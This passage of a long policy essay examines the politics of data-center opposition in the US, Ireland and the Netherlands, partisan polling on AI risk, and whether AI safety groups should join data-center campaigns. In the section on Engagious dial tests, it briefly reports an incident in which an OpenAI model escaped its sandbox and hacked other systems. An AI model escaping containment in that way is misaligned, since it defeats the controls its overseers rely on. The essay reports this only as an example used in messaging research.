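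### A Democratic issue, or one Republicans will adopt?

It is plausible that Democrats won the issue this year and that Republicans will increasingly treat opposition to data centers as a Democratic position. It is also plausible that Republicans, having seen what happened to Husted, will move toward their own voters on the issue.

The election made the first reading more likely in Washington. The Republicans who most wanted Congress to act tended to represent competitive districts, and many of those districts elected Democrats. Bresnahan, who told the Speaker that communities were begging for help, will not be in the next Congress. The remaining Republicans mostly hold safer seats, where a primary challenger backed by Trump is a bigger danger than a Democrat. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, and Edwards writes that experts are already discussing which data center rules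 the party might pursue. If Democrats pass a bill and Trump vetoes it, voters will see party leaders take opposite sides as clearly as Johnson and Goldwater did on civil rights in 1964.

The second reading has more support in the states. CBS News' *Data center boom puts Republicans in a bind before midterm elections* (2026) cites research showing that 75 percent of data centers under construction, and 80 percent of those planned, are in mainly Republican states. Humans First counted 114 proposed large projects in 92 deep-red counties. County commissioners and state legislators there will keep facing angry Republicans whatever Trump posts, and the local votes suggest that ignoring them carries some risk.

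On the right, the most direct response since November 3 has come from Humans First. Kremer listed data centers alongside gas prices and tariffs as costs "coming out of people's pockets" and asked politicians to return control to communities. She had an interest in saying this before the election too, so a better test will come in 2027, when Republican legislators in states like Texas decide, with no election a few weeks away, whether to keep the promises their candidates made in August.

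Both readings will most likely prove right in different places, with the fight over data centers partisan in Congress and much more mixed in statehouses and counties. In that case, an AI safety group would risk much less by helping a Republican commissioner in Tennessee than by appearing with Sanders at a press conference.

By November, members of Congress had split along party lines over data centers, but not yet over the rest of AI policy. On Newsweek's scale, Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centers and Democrats averaged 1.97. The two parties' averages were close in the other four categories: safety, regulation, national security, and jobs and the economy.

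## Data center limits in Ireland and the Netherlands

Ireland and the Netherlands both restricted data centers before the AI boom. Their politicians argued about electricity, farmland and foreign technology companies, much as Americans do now. In Ireland, the left failed to win a national ban, but an energy regulator's rules had a similar effect around Dublin. In the Netherlands, socialists, strict Calvinists and the far right voted together to stop one huge project.

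### Ireland's Greens vote against a moratorium

Data centers used 5 percent of Ireland's metered electricity in 2015 and 23 percent in 2025, according to figures the country's Central Statistics Office published in July 2026. Data centers accounted for about three-quarters of the growth in national consumption over that decade. Virginia's share is slightly higher, but the state belongs to a much larger regional grid.

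Ireland's two big center-right parties, Fianna Fáil and Fine Gael, welcomed the data center industry. They governed with the Green Party from June 2020 to January 2025, with the Greens' Eamon Ryan as environment minister. In 2024 Ryan defended his role in making Ireland "the world's leading centre of data centres", according to The Irish Times' *Data centres accounted for more than fifth of Ireland’s electricity usage* (2025).

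People Before Profit, a small socialist party, demanded the ban. On June 16, 2021, it introduced a bill in Ireland's parliament to restrict data centers and fossil fuel projects to help meet the country's climate targets (Oireachtas, 2021). Data Center Dynamics' *Bill banning new data center developments introduced in Ireland* (2021) describes the proposed ban as absolute. The bill would also have stopped new terminals for liquefied natural gas.

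When the lower house debated the bill on September 30, its sponsor, Bríd Smith, told members that "it is either data centres or climate action" and that the Greens in particular had to choose. Supporters also made arguments that had little to do with carbon (Oireachtas, 2021). One complained that data centers create few jobs and exist to serve social media companies that treat their users as the product. Smith wanted construction workers to build homes rather than data centers.

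The previous evening, the house had rejected a milder motion from the Social Democrats, which called for a moratorium until the government had studied the consequences. An opposition member said the vote was 82 to 61, with all 12 Greens against. If the Greens had voted for the motion, it would have passed by 73 to 70.

Brian Leddin, a Green member from Limerick, called a moratorium "a blunt instrument". He agreed that the Dublin area had too little electricity for more data centers, but wanted them built on the west and south coasts, where they could use future offshore wind power. The government objected mainly on legal grounds, with a junior minister arguing that planning law should not decide the outcome of applications in advance.

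In *Speech on Planning and Development (Climate Emergency Measures) (Amendment) Bill 2021*, Bacik (2021) explained that the Labour Party supported the People Before Profit bill on climate grounds. A People Before Profit member recalls in Dublin People's *Council passes motion to restrict the building of any more data centres* that the government parties voted it down. Smith proposed a ban again in June 2023 (Finnerty, 2023, *People Before Profit TD proposes ban on new data centres*).

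The call for a national ban in Ireland came from the left and was explicitly about the climate, but the party most committed to climate policy opposed it. One of the bill's supporters told the Greens that they would have voted for it if they had been in opposition. That is plausible, because the vote divided the government from its opponents at least as neatly as it divided right from left. But Leddin's argument also reflected a real disagreement about how to cut emissions. The Irish Greens' position shows that environmentalists don't always want to block data centers, which an American might not expect.

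### South Dublin's ban and the regulator's rules

People Before Profit had more success locally. South Dublin had 34 of the country's 66 data centers in May 2021. In March 2022, Councillor Madeleine Johansson proposed banning any more under the county's development plan for 2022 to 2028. She argued that the area's electricity grid had no capacity left and that EirGrid, the national grid operator, had announced it would grant no further connections around Dublin until 2028 (South Dublin County Council, 2022).

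Officials recommended removing the ban from the final plan. In June, Johansson defended the ban in South Dublin County Council's *Motion No. 16* (2022) with a much longer argument that began with Ireland's climate targets and then turned to water and electricity. The policy was the same as in March, but the number and order of the reasons for it had changed.

The Echo's *Strong stance taken on plans for data centres* reports that councillors voted for the ban both times, against the advice of their chief executive and the national planning regulator. People Before Profit held only a few seats on the council, so most of the votes must have come from other parties and independents. The Irish Times' *South Dublin County Council ordered to reverse ban on developing data centres* (2022) describes councillors as increasingly concerned about the grid, and this concern may have persuaded some who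 would not have voted for a climate measure.

In August 2022 Peter Burke, a Fine Gael junior minister, ordered the council to reverse the ban because it breached national and regional policy. Data Center Dynamics' *Dublin council folds to ministerial order to overturn data center ban* reports that Eoin Ó Broin of Sinn Féin, the largest opposition party, was among the politicians who objected. According to Newsgroup, Burke issued the final direction on November 18, which outraged Johansson.

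The order may have made little practical difference. EirGrid's block on new connections was still in force, so a developer with planning permission might have had no electricity (Data Center Dynamics, *Irish government tells South Dublin council to reverse ban on data centers*).

That block followed a decision by the Commission for Regulation of Utilities, which oversees the energy industry. On November 23, 2021, after EirGrid warned about the security of the electricity supply, the commission told grid operators to consider, among other things, whether a proposed data center was in a part of the grid short of capacity. The commission answers to a parliamentary committee, not a minister, according to a government reply in the Oireachtas (2024).

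There was no formal moratorium, but the law firm William Fry concludes in *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections* that the criteria were so strict that they amounted to one in practice. South Dublin's officials insisted that none existed, and the commission considered one inappropriate and contrary to government policy.

A government that had voted against a moratorium in September accepted something close to one in November. It could accept this partly because the regulator presented the decision as a way to avoid blackouts, and because engineers rather than socialists had asked for it. But the regulator's rule was also milder than the bill. It allowed projects in places with spare capacity, as Leddin wanted, and the regulator could change it without a new law. We can't separate the effect of the technical framing from that of the more flexible policy.

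### Ireland reopens the grid

The commission, or CRU, replaced the 2021 rules in December 2025. A new data center must now provide enough generation or storage, on site or nearby, to match the most electricity it could draw from the grid. The Irish Times' *New data centres must generate and supply electricity to wider market* (2025) reports that this power must be available to homes and other businesses. Developers must also cover at least 80 percent of their annual demand with additional renewable projects in Ireland, which they have six years to get running.

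The renewable requirement makes the new policy more of a climate measure than the old one, although the Greens had left government by then. Fianna Fáil and Fine Gael now govern with independents. But the policy lets the industry grow. EirGrid expects data centers to use 31 percent of the country's electricity by 2034, based on contracts already signed.

In January 2026 the government followed with a plan of 17 actions to put energy-intensive industry next to renewable power, according to Mondaq, which is close to what Leddin had proposed in 2021. People Before Profit put data centers on the national agenda, but the policy that lasted came from the parties and officials who had rejected its proposed ban.

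### A Dutch town votes out its data center

The Dutch restrictions began in 2019, when Amsterdam and the neighboring municipality of Haarlemmermeer paused new data centers. GroenLinks, the Dutch green party, was then the largest party in Amsterdam's governing coalition. In a committee debate in the lower house, a member of parliament recalled that Haarlemmermeer had too little power capacity and space (Tweede Kamer, *Verslag van een commissiedebat*, 2022). Amsterdam ended its pause in 2020 but confined new data centers to designated areas and limited how much power they could add.

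A dispute in Zeewolde, a town on reclaimed farmland east of Amsterdam, made data centers a national issue. Meta wanted to build the country's largest data center there, on 166 hectares (about 410 acres). It would have used as much electricity as 460,000 households.

On December 16, 2021, the town council voted 11 to 8 to rezone the land. Residents, farmers and environmental parties opposed the plan, according to the technology magazine Computable, but the joint local group of Labour and GroenLinks cast the deciding votes in favor. DutchNews.nl's *Small Dutch town Zeewolde backs massive Facebook data centre* (2021) reports that the national leader of GroenLinks, Jesse Klaver, called this "extraordinarily stupid" on television. The town's planning chief had promised property taxes, jobs and waste heat for homes, though the details of the heating scheme were vague.

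Three months later Leefbaar Zeewolde, a local party that opposed the project, doubled its seats to 10 of 19, an absolute majority. That is rare in the Netherlands, where many parties usually share power. NL Times' *Facebook data center dealt a blow with Zeewolde election results* (2022) reports that the party's leader, Tom Zonneveld, believed the data center had decided the election. DutchNews.nl's *Town council says no* (2022) says the party objected mainly to the loss of farmland.

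People in Zeewolde could therefore vote against the councillors who had approved the data center without choosing between the national left and right. Leefbaar Zeewolde had no national leader whose views on other subjects might have put them off.

### Two motions on one afternoon

The new council could not easily undo the rezoning, so opponents turned to the national government, which owned part of the site. The Senate had already passed a motion in December to delay the sale of that land. According to Computable, only the four governing parties voted against it: the center-right VVD, the Christian Democrats (CDA), the liberal D66 and the ChristenUnie, a smaller Christian party.

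By March 22, 2022, six days after the local elections, two of the four had changed sides. Eerste Kamer's *Stemming motie Interpellatie-Koffeman* (2022), the official record of the Senate's next vote on Zeewolde, shows every group except the VVD and the CDA in favor of blocking the data center. The senator for the SGP, a strict Calvinist party, had doubts about the legal details but urged the minister to try every legal "goat path" to stop it.

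A week later, the lower house voted on a motion from Christine Teunissen of the Party for the Animals, an animal rights and environmental party. She asked the government to use its powers to prevent the data center unless it could establish that the project was consistent with national policy. The same afternoon, the house voted on another of her motions, which called for recognizing limits to economic growth. The table gives the results from Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Hoofdlijnendebat Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (2022), leaving out two small breakaway groups.

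| Parties | Block the Zeewolde data center | Recognize limits to growth |
|---|---|---|
| Socialists, Labour, GroenLinks, Party for the Animals, Volt, DENK | For | For |
| ChristenUnie | For | For |
| D66 (liberal) | For | Against |
| SGP (Calvinist), BBB (farmers' party) | For | Against |
| JA21 (conservative), Forum for Democracy (far right) | For | Against |
| VVD (center-right), CDA (Christian Democrat) | Against | Against |
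| PVV (anti-immigration right) | Against | Against |
| **Result** | **Passed** | **Failed** |

Because the two motions had the same author and the same voters, they are about as close as real politics comes to an experiment on whether opposing a data center means accepting an environmentalist's other beliefs. Four parties on the right accepted her demand about the data center but rejected her view of growth.

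The wording of the Zeewolde motion must have helped. Teunissen listed the demands on energy, fertile farmland and fresh water, along with growing local resistance. She did not mention carbon emissions or climate change. Republicans in American polls are also much more likely to share concerns about farmland and water supply than about emissions.

Meta suspended the project within about an hour of the vote. The company said it wanted to be a good neighbor and considered local support essential, according to Computable. It abandoned the project that summer. NL Times' *Court strikes down Meta's data center plans in Zeewolde* (2023) explains that the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, struck down the zoning plan in September 2023, so no other company could revive the project either. The objectors included the farmers' organization LTO Noord and the residents' group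 DataTruc Zeewolde, according to Computable.

### Opposite complaints about wind turbines

The parties that voted together disagreed about energy. In the committee debate in June 2022, Teunissen and GroenLinks worried that huge data centers would use up scarce renewable power and slow the transition away from fossil fuels. Joost Eerdmans, speaking for both JA21 and the farmers' party, complained that data centers brought countless wind turbines, which spoiled the landscape and bothered people nearby. The Zeewolde data center alone would have needed about 115 turbines.

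People who want more wind turbines and people who want fewer can both oppose a data center. If Meta had offered to use nuclear power, Eerdmans might have lost one of his objections while Teunissen kept most of hers. Their agreement on the data center didn't make them allies on other issues. Farmers were then protesting against plans to cut nitrogen pollution. Those plans would have meant fewer livestock, which the Party for the Animals had long wanted.

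The PVV, Geert Wilders's anti-immigration party, took inconsistent positions on the data center. In January its members on the provincial council of Flevoland, which includes Zeewolde, had proposed a motion against the plan with JA21, the Party for the Animals and 50PLUS, a pensioners' party. Their motion, Provinciale Staten van Flevoland's *Reactieve aanwijzing bestemmingsplan Trekkersveld IV t.b.v. datacenter in Zeewolde* (2022), objected to wasted heat, the removal of topsoil and the town's financial risk. The party's senators also voted to block the data center, but a week later its members in the lower house voted against blocking it.

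Their spokesperson, Van Weerdenburg, said in June that the PVV was not against data centers in general and worried how foreign investors would see such a late reversal. She blamed the power shortage on a "green church" that insisted on renewable energy. When Teunissen defended Zeewolde's farmland, Van Weerdenburg called it chutzpah, coming from a party that wanted fewer livestock. Her criticism resembles the American accusation that opposition to data centers is environmentalism in disguise. But it did not drive away the other right-wing parties, perhaps because farmers were among the opponents.

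Some complaints drew support across the political spectrum more easily. Renske Leijten of the Socialist Party described how government officials had worked out of public view since 2017, under the code name Project Tulip, to bring Facebook to the Netherlands. The ChristenUnie's speaker complained that councillors were under enormous pressure and that heavy electricity users received tax discounts. Objections to secrecy and tax breaks also appeal to both American parties.

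### A Christian Democrat limits the largest sites

Hugo de Jonge, the minister for housing and spatial planning, whose own party, the CDA, voted against blocking Zeewolde, introduced the national restrictions. He announced a nine-month halt to permits for data centers that covered at least 10 hectares and needed at least 70 megawatts on February 16, 2022, in Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister voor Volkshuisvesting en Ruimtelijke Ordening* (2022). The halt did not apply to Zeewolde, or to Het Hogeland and Hollands Kroon, two northern municipalities that national policy had already designated for such sites.

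De Jonge's reasons were that the Netherlands is short of space and that the largest data centers take a disproportionate share of its renewable power. Computable reports that in June the cabinet proposed a decree to ban these data centers permanently except in parts of the two exempt municipalities, which already had large data centers from companies such as Google and Microsoft.

None of the parties that spoke in that month's committee debate wanted to leave such decisions to towns like Zeewolde. Even the VVD, which had voted against blocking Meta, supported national limits, but its speaker argued that the government had to respect proper procedure on a project already so far along. Some votes for the data center were therefore objections to changing the rules late, and the parties were closer on policy than the vote made it appear.

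The exemptions also drew opposition. In July the government of Het Hogeland protested that it did not want the data centers either, according to Omroep Het Hogeland's *Gemeentebestuur maakt bezwaar tegen kabinetsbesluit over bouw hyperscale-datacenters* (2022). Tweede Kamer's *Datacenters* (2022) records a September speech in which the ChristenUnie's Pieter Grinwis told the lower house that "victory began at Zeewolde". He then brought up a Microsoft data center in Hollands Kroon that had used 84 million liters of drinking water for cooling in 2021.

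### The two countries compared

| Restriction | Who decided | Main reasons | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irish national ban, 2021 | Lower house | Climate | People Before Profit, Social Democrats, Labour | Fianna Fáil, Fine Gael, Greens | Failed |
| South Dublin ban, 2022 | County council | Grid, climate, water | People Before Profit and other councillors | Fine Gael minister, council officials | Minister reversed it |
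| Irish grid rules, 2021 and 2025 | Independent regulator | Secure electricity supply, later also renewables | No party vote | No party vote | Near-halt around Dublin, then growth with conditions |
| Blocking Zeewolde, 2022 | Local voters and both houses of parliament | Farmland, electricity, water | Left, greens, D66, small Christian parties, farmers' party, JA21, Forum for Democracy | VVD, CDA, PVV in the lower house | Meta withdrew |
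| Dutch limits on the largest sites, 2022 | Christian Democrat minister | Scarce space and renewable power | Wide support for national control | Het Hogeland objected to its exemption | Nine-month halt, then a proposed lasting ban |

The Dutch votes show that limits on data centers need not be left-wing. Ireland is a more mixed case. The left led the campaign for a ban there, but a People Before Profit politician seeking the broadest possible support would have done better with the argument Johansson used in March than with the one she used in June. In both countries, the restrictions that governments accepted were narrower than a national ban and were justified by shortages of power or space.

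AI risk hardly came up in these debates. None of the opening statements in the Dutch committee debate mentioned AI, and the Irish speakers who questioned the purpose of data centers talked about social media and consumerism. The debates took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so few politicians had a reason to connect data centers with AI risk. Even the regulator's summary of its 2025 policy covers only energy and the digital economy. The two countries therefore provide evidence on whether opposition to data centers becomes associated with the left, but not on whether that association spreads to AI safety.

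### Why American parties may behave differently

A Dutch conservative could oppose Meta's Zeewolde project and still follow a party on the right. The VVD and the PVV voted to let the project continue, but JA21, the farmers' party and the SGP did not. The Netherlands elects the 150 members of its lower house by proportional representation, and a party can win a seat with less than 1 percent of the vote, so small parties can survive by taking positions that larger ones avoid.

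American conservatives have only one large party, and its leader supports data centers. A Republican politician who disagrees has to do so inside the party and risks a primary challenge. In Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus's experiments, party cues had a stronger effect when the two parties were each united and far apart. The Dutch parliament was not divided that way, and even the four parties in government split evenly over Zeewolde.

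The Dutch votes also carried little political risk for their supporters, because they were requests to the government about a single site for a foreign company that few Dutch people felt loyal to. They show how politicians voted, not how the parties' voters felt. A local party's victory in Zeewolde is better evidence of public opinion, but it was in one small town and is more like the recalls in Piqua, Ohio, than anything in Congress.

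American states would find Ireland's regulator even harder to copy. Its members could restrict data centers' connections to the grid without asking any party to take a public position, so voters got few cues about which side to take. American states have utility regulators too, but governors or legislatures appoint most of them. In some states, including Georgia, voters elect them, so a decision about grid connections can become an election issue.

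## Whether views on data centers carry over to AI safety

American voters, unlike Irish and Dutch voters, have been hearing about data centers and AI risk at the same time. If the partisan associations of data centers spread to AI safety, Republican support for AI safety should fall behind Democratic support as the data center fight grows. Pollsters have asked about AI often enough to look for this shift, although they seldom repeat a question and publish the answers by party.

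### Worry about AI and support for rules

In a June 2025 survey by Pew Research Center (2025), 51 percent of Democrats and 50 percent of Republicans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans considered AI very risky for society in a University of Wisconsin survey that October.

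By September 2026, Democrats were much more worried about AI than Republicans. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). In a YouGov poll, 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious (*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026).

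The parties are much closer on AI safety policy. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes a June survey of 1,007 likely voters in which 82 percent of Democrats and 77 percent of Republicans preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation. In *Trump and AI* (2026), a September poll of the same size, large majorities of both parties put safety ahead of innovation.

| Poll | View | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap (points) |
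|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| Eom and colleagues, October 2025 | AI is very or extremely risky for society | 49% | 47% | 2 |
| YouGov, March 2026 | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 46% | 37% | 9 |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | More concerned than excited about AI | 61% | 52% | 9 |
| | Mandatory standards rather than no regulation | 82% | 77% | 5 |
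| | Mandatory safety tests before release | 72% | 72% | 0 |
| | Export controls on AI to adversaries | 61% | 72% | −11 |
| *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | Safety is a higher priority than innovation | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| YouGov, September 2026 | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| Labow, September 2026 | AI is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% | 22 |

The question about mandatory standards made agreement easy, because the alternative was no regulation, which only 8 percent of voters chose. But Republicans and Democrats also equally supported safety tests before release, a question that left more room to disagree. Republicans supported export controls more than Democrats did, as well as national security testing of the most capable models (65 to 56 percent). Republicans can evidently be relaxed about the pace of AI and still want the government to test it.

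In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults also said that keeping AI under human control was an extremely or very important priority for the government, with similar shares in both parties. Democrats cared more about environmental harm and Republicans cared more about competing with China, according to Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports that concern about AI's environmental impact has also grown over the past year. The parties therefore agree on AI safety's central demand, but a campaign that presented it as part of an environmental cause would tie it to an issue that divides them.

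### The parties changed places before the data center fight

Republicans used to worry more about AI than Democrats did. In 2021 and 2023, the share who were more concerned than excited about AI was about 15 points higher among Republicans, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). Between 2023 and June 2025, the Republican share fell by 9 points while the Democratic share rose. By June 2025, the gap between the parties had therefore shifted by about 16 points. This was nine months before Sanders announced his moratorium, and before data centers had become a major national issue.

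A Fox News poll fits the same timing. The share of voters who were extremely or very worried about AI rose by 7 points in the two years to December 2025, with increases of 10 points among Democrats and 11 among independents. If Democrats and Republicans each made up about 43 percent of voters, the increase among Republicans must have been only about 3 points. Yet the increase was 10 points among rural voters, who lean heavily Republican. Nearby data center disputes may have made rural people more worried about AI, a kind of carry-over that AI safety groups would welcome, but the pollsters didn't ask voters for their reasons.

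The change of president is a simpler explanation for the reversal. Republicans were more worried about AI while Joe Biden was in office, and Democrats became more worried under Trump. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) finds a related reversal in confidence that the government can regulate AI effectively. A change in who runs the government would easily explain this second reversal, which is hard to attribute to data centers.

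Views of individual companies also suggest that Trump matters. In a Harris poll, OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, according to Axios (2026). Anthropic's gap was only 1 point in 2026. Anthropic also needs enormous data centers, but it had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against using its technology for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Two companies are a small sample, but a company's relations with Trump seem to affect its partisan gap more than its data centers do.

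The evidence for 2026, when the data center fight became national, is less clear. The AI Policy Institute's 9-point partisan gap in concern is wider than Pew's 1-point gap a year earlier, but the surveys used different samples and answer choices, and the 9-point gap has a margin of error of about 10 points. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) shows overall concern rising only from 50 to 52 percent between June 2025 and June 2026. If the gap in Pew's survey also grew to 9 points, about 47 or 48 percent of Republicans would be concerned, slightly fewer than the year before. Views on data centers carrying over to AI safety could explain such a drop, but so could Trump's enthusiasm for AI.

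The two largest gaps in the table come from YouGov and AP-NORC polls taken in the second half of September. On September 14, Trump had called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...*, 2026), the same word he has used for climate change for years. Leaders of the AI companies were calling for a slowdown at about the same time, and Trump objected that a slowdown would help China. The polls asked about the same fears soon after he dismissed them, so they can't separate his influence on Republicans from that of the data center fight.

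Competition with China probably also explains part of the gap. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarizes a September POLITICO poll in which 63 percent of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. They were split on whether to slow down and risk falling behind, and Trump voters were especially likely to value the American lead.

Voters have not clearly assigned AI to either party. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that a New York Times/Siena poll gave Republicans a small edge on handling it. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) gave Democrats a 42 to 29 percent lead on AI. But Democrats also led by 12 points on which party should control the House, so their 13-point lead on AI may reflect little more than their general popularity that month. When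 AP-NORC let people choose neither party, 39 percent did, and those who picked a party split almost evenly. By October, POLITICO's poll suggested that voters linked data centers more clearly to one party.

### Voters who answered questions about both

The AI Policy Institute's June survey comes closest to linking data centers with AI safety. In one question, voters preferred banning local data centers to allowing them with no AI-specific rules, by 57 to 21 percent. In another, the alternative was a data center whose AI systems had to follow guardrails, including protections against extreme risks. Support for the ban fell to 38 percent, and 47 percent preferred the regulated data center.

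Many voters can therefore connect data centers with the AI inside them, at least after a pollster has linked the two. But the guardrails included job protections such as worker retraining, which may have appealed to people who were not thinking about AI risk. The questions also can't show whether Republicans who come to see the campaign against data centers as Democratic then turn against AI safety.

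When the alternative was a data center without AI rules, 63 percent of Democrats and 49 percent of Republicans preferred a ban. The institute also says that 72 percent of Democrats and 76 percent of Republicans accept a data center with guardrails. Those figures can't come from the question that offered guardrails or a ban, because only 47 percent of all voters chose guardrails there. They match a question that offered only a regulated or an unregulated data center, so respondents couldn't refuse both.

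The 19-point fall in support for a ban is also awkward for an alliance. If AI safety groups got the guardrails they want, some of their allies would stop opposing data centers.

### Masley's case against relying on the backlash

Masley worries about AI risk but has spent much of the past year and a half disputing popular claims about data centers' use of water and energy. Masley suspects that the backlash against data centers is neutral to somewhat harmful for AI safety, but acknowledges being unsure.

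One of Masley's reasons is that the backlash doesn't seem to be about AI risk. When a Heatmap poll let people write down why they opposed data centers, very few gave a reason related to AI safety. Masley infers that we can learn little about someone's view of advanced AI from their view of data centers. The University of Virginia's survey of opponents suggests the same.

But people don't always know what influences their views, as Cohen's experiment showed. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the think tank Carnegie, told ChinaTalk that people are projecting onto data centers their wider concerns about AI and the strange ways technology is changing their lives. He also recalled a backlash against Amazon's logistics centers, so some people may simply dislike big new buildings.

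If Masley is right, an alliance against data centers would win fewer converts to AI safety than the alliance's supporters hope. It would also be less likely to make AI safety partisan, unless voters saw the same politicians and organizations campaigning on both issues.

Masley also argues, more unusually, that environmental claims about AI undermine the case that it is dangerous. Someone who thinks a single chatbot prompt is shockingly wasteful will find it hard to believe that it does something powerful. Masley has met people who wouldn't try chatbots for environmental reasons and so never saw how fast chatbots were improving. They can end up convinced that AI is useless and that data centers are evil, while AI safety advocates are trying to persuade them that AI may become too capable to control.

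This mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is Masley's own experience, and the mechanism can't apply to most of the public. In POLITICO's polls, 63 percent of Americans thought in September that AI might destroy humanity, and in October half opposed a data center within three miles. Even if these groups overlapped as little as possible, about a quarter of the opponents would believe AI could be that powerful, and the real share is probably much higher. The belief that AI is useless may be more common among activists, whom AI safety groups would be working with.

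Masley also worries that voters would see a candidate who wants to ban data centers as tougher on AI companies than one who wants strict rules to prevent AI catastrophes, although a state moratorium doesn't affect the most dangerous models. A politician who has backed a moratorium may then get credit for doing something about AI, and a later bill on AI models may look unnecessary. This could happen without any partisan split, because Republicans and Democrats could both settle for moratoriums.

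The midterm campaign gave some support to this fear, since many candidates who promised to stop data centers said little about AI models. But voters don't seem to see a ban as a substitute for rules. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, more people chose the regulated data center than the ban, and Quinnipiac found that 71 percent of voters preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails. However, campaigns seldom offer voters the choice as clearly as polls do.

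Alliances against data centers could also damage AI safety's credibility among experts and officials of either party. Masley thinks serious people could easily lump AI risk together with exaggerated claims about water and conclude that both come from a general dislike of AI. An AI safety group that joins a campaign could reduce this risk by refusing to repeat claims it knows are false. Masley doesn't think the AI safety movement should shun data center opponents, and calls the backlash, at its best, a good opportunity to invite more people to think seriously about AI.

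### A way into the conversation

This is also the main reply to Masley. AI safety groups could not easily start a conversation with ordinary voters on their own, but some people who come to a meeting about a data center might listen to an argument about what the industry is building.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes an attempt to find such an argument. In July and August 2026, Engagious played messages about AI risk to groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who recorded their reactions as they listened. The message that worked began with present problems, including jobs, harm to children and data centers. It then described an incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its "sandbox", the closed environment meant to contain it, and hacked others. It raised catastrophic risks only after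 that, along with proposed rules such as government testing and a way to shut AI down in a crisis.

An earlier version relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. When Engagious replaced them with the sandbox incident, both groups found catastrophic risk more plausible. Conservatives still distrusted the idea of "more regulation", but grudgingly accepted specific rules. They had supported those rules in the first round too, whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

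Mentioning data centers evidently didn't stop conservatives from listening to the rest of the message. But Engagious didn't test a version without them, and most of the persuasive effect seems to have come from the sandbox incident. These were also focus groups, which are better for finding a promising message than for estimating how many voters it would persuade. The participants heard a script that Engagious had written, whereas at a real hearing an AI safety group would be one speaker among many, and its partners would have their own goals for the discussion.

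Some partners in an alliance against data centers would steer the opposition toward goals other than AI safety. In a July 2026 essay on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders also call opposition to data centers a starting point, but they want people to move on to taxing AI and limiting corporate power. They dismiss much of the debate over AI safety as marketing by companies that profit from making their products seem dangerous. A voter persuaded by the essay would become more critical of AI companies and more skeptical of AI safety.

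Leicht doubts that a broad coalition against AI could agree on policy even if the conversation went well. People who fear for their jobs mainly want to keep AI out of workplaces. Companies could comply by using their best models internally to build better ones, which is close to the worst fear of people worried about losing control of AI. Both groups might support a pause on building data centers, but they would want different things from it.

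### Biden's order and the movement's donors

Prominent Republicans had begun to associate AI safety with the left well before anyone proposed an alliance against data centers. In October 2023, Biden signed an executive order that required companies to report the results of safety tests on their most powerful models and also covered civil rights and workers' interests. Many AI safety advocates supported the order, partly because they didn't expect Congress to act soon, but unlike a bill, it couldn't have Republican co-sponsors. In their 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal the order, which they said imposed "Radical Leftwing Ideas" on AI. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

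The AI safety movement's money and social circles encouraged the same impression. Many early AI safety advocates came from effective altruism, which tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. One of effective altruism's largest funders is Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who pledged $20 million to help defeat Trump in 2016. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* reports that many people who want AI to advance with few restrictions consider effective altruism inherently left-wing. Several of them, including the investors David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, took positions in Trump's administration. Transformer gets most of its funding from Moskovitz's foundation, but this part of its account is unflattering to the foundation's cause.

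So far this label seems to have stuck more with politicians and investors than with voters. In the summer of 2025, almost two years after Biden's order, Republicans were as worried about AI as Democrats. Republicans' concern had fallen since 2023, perhaps partly because of the order, but few voters had probably heard of the order or effective altruism.

These older associations weaken the argument for staying out of alliances against data centers, because staying out wouldn't remove them. But they can also strengthen it, because appearing beside Sanders would confirm the suspicion of Republican officials who already think the movement is left-wing. A movement they had never heard of would have less to lose. Appearing beside conservative farmers might weaken the suspicion.

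### Trump's changing statements

*Trump and AI* reports a poll that began the day after Trump's "hoax" remark. Republicans hadn't adopted his view. Only 18 percent of them put innovation ahead of safety, and 40 percent approved of his AI policy, compared with 77 percent who approved of how he was handling his job. But the remark had only two days to spread, and 42 percent had no opinion of his AI policy. A clear signal from Trump could still sway those Republicans in either direction.

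Trump then became less dismissive. On October 4 he announced an AI task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'...* (2026). Three days later, Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) reported that most voters wanted new regulations and thought his administration was taking the risks too lightly. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters's *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (2026).

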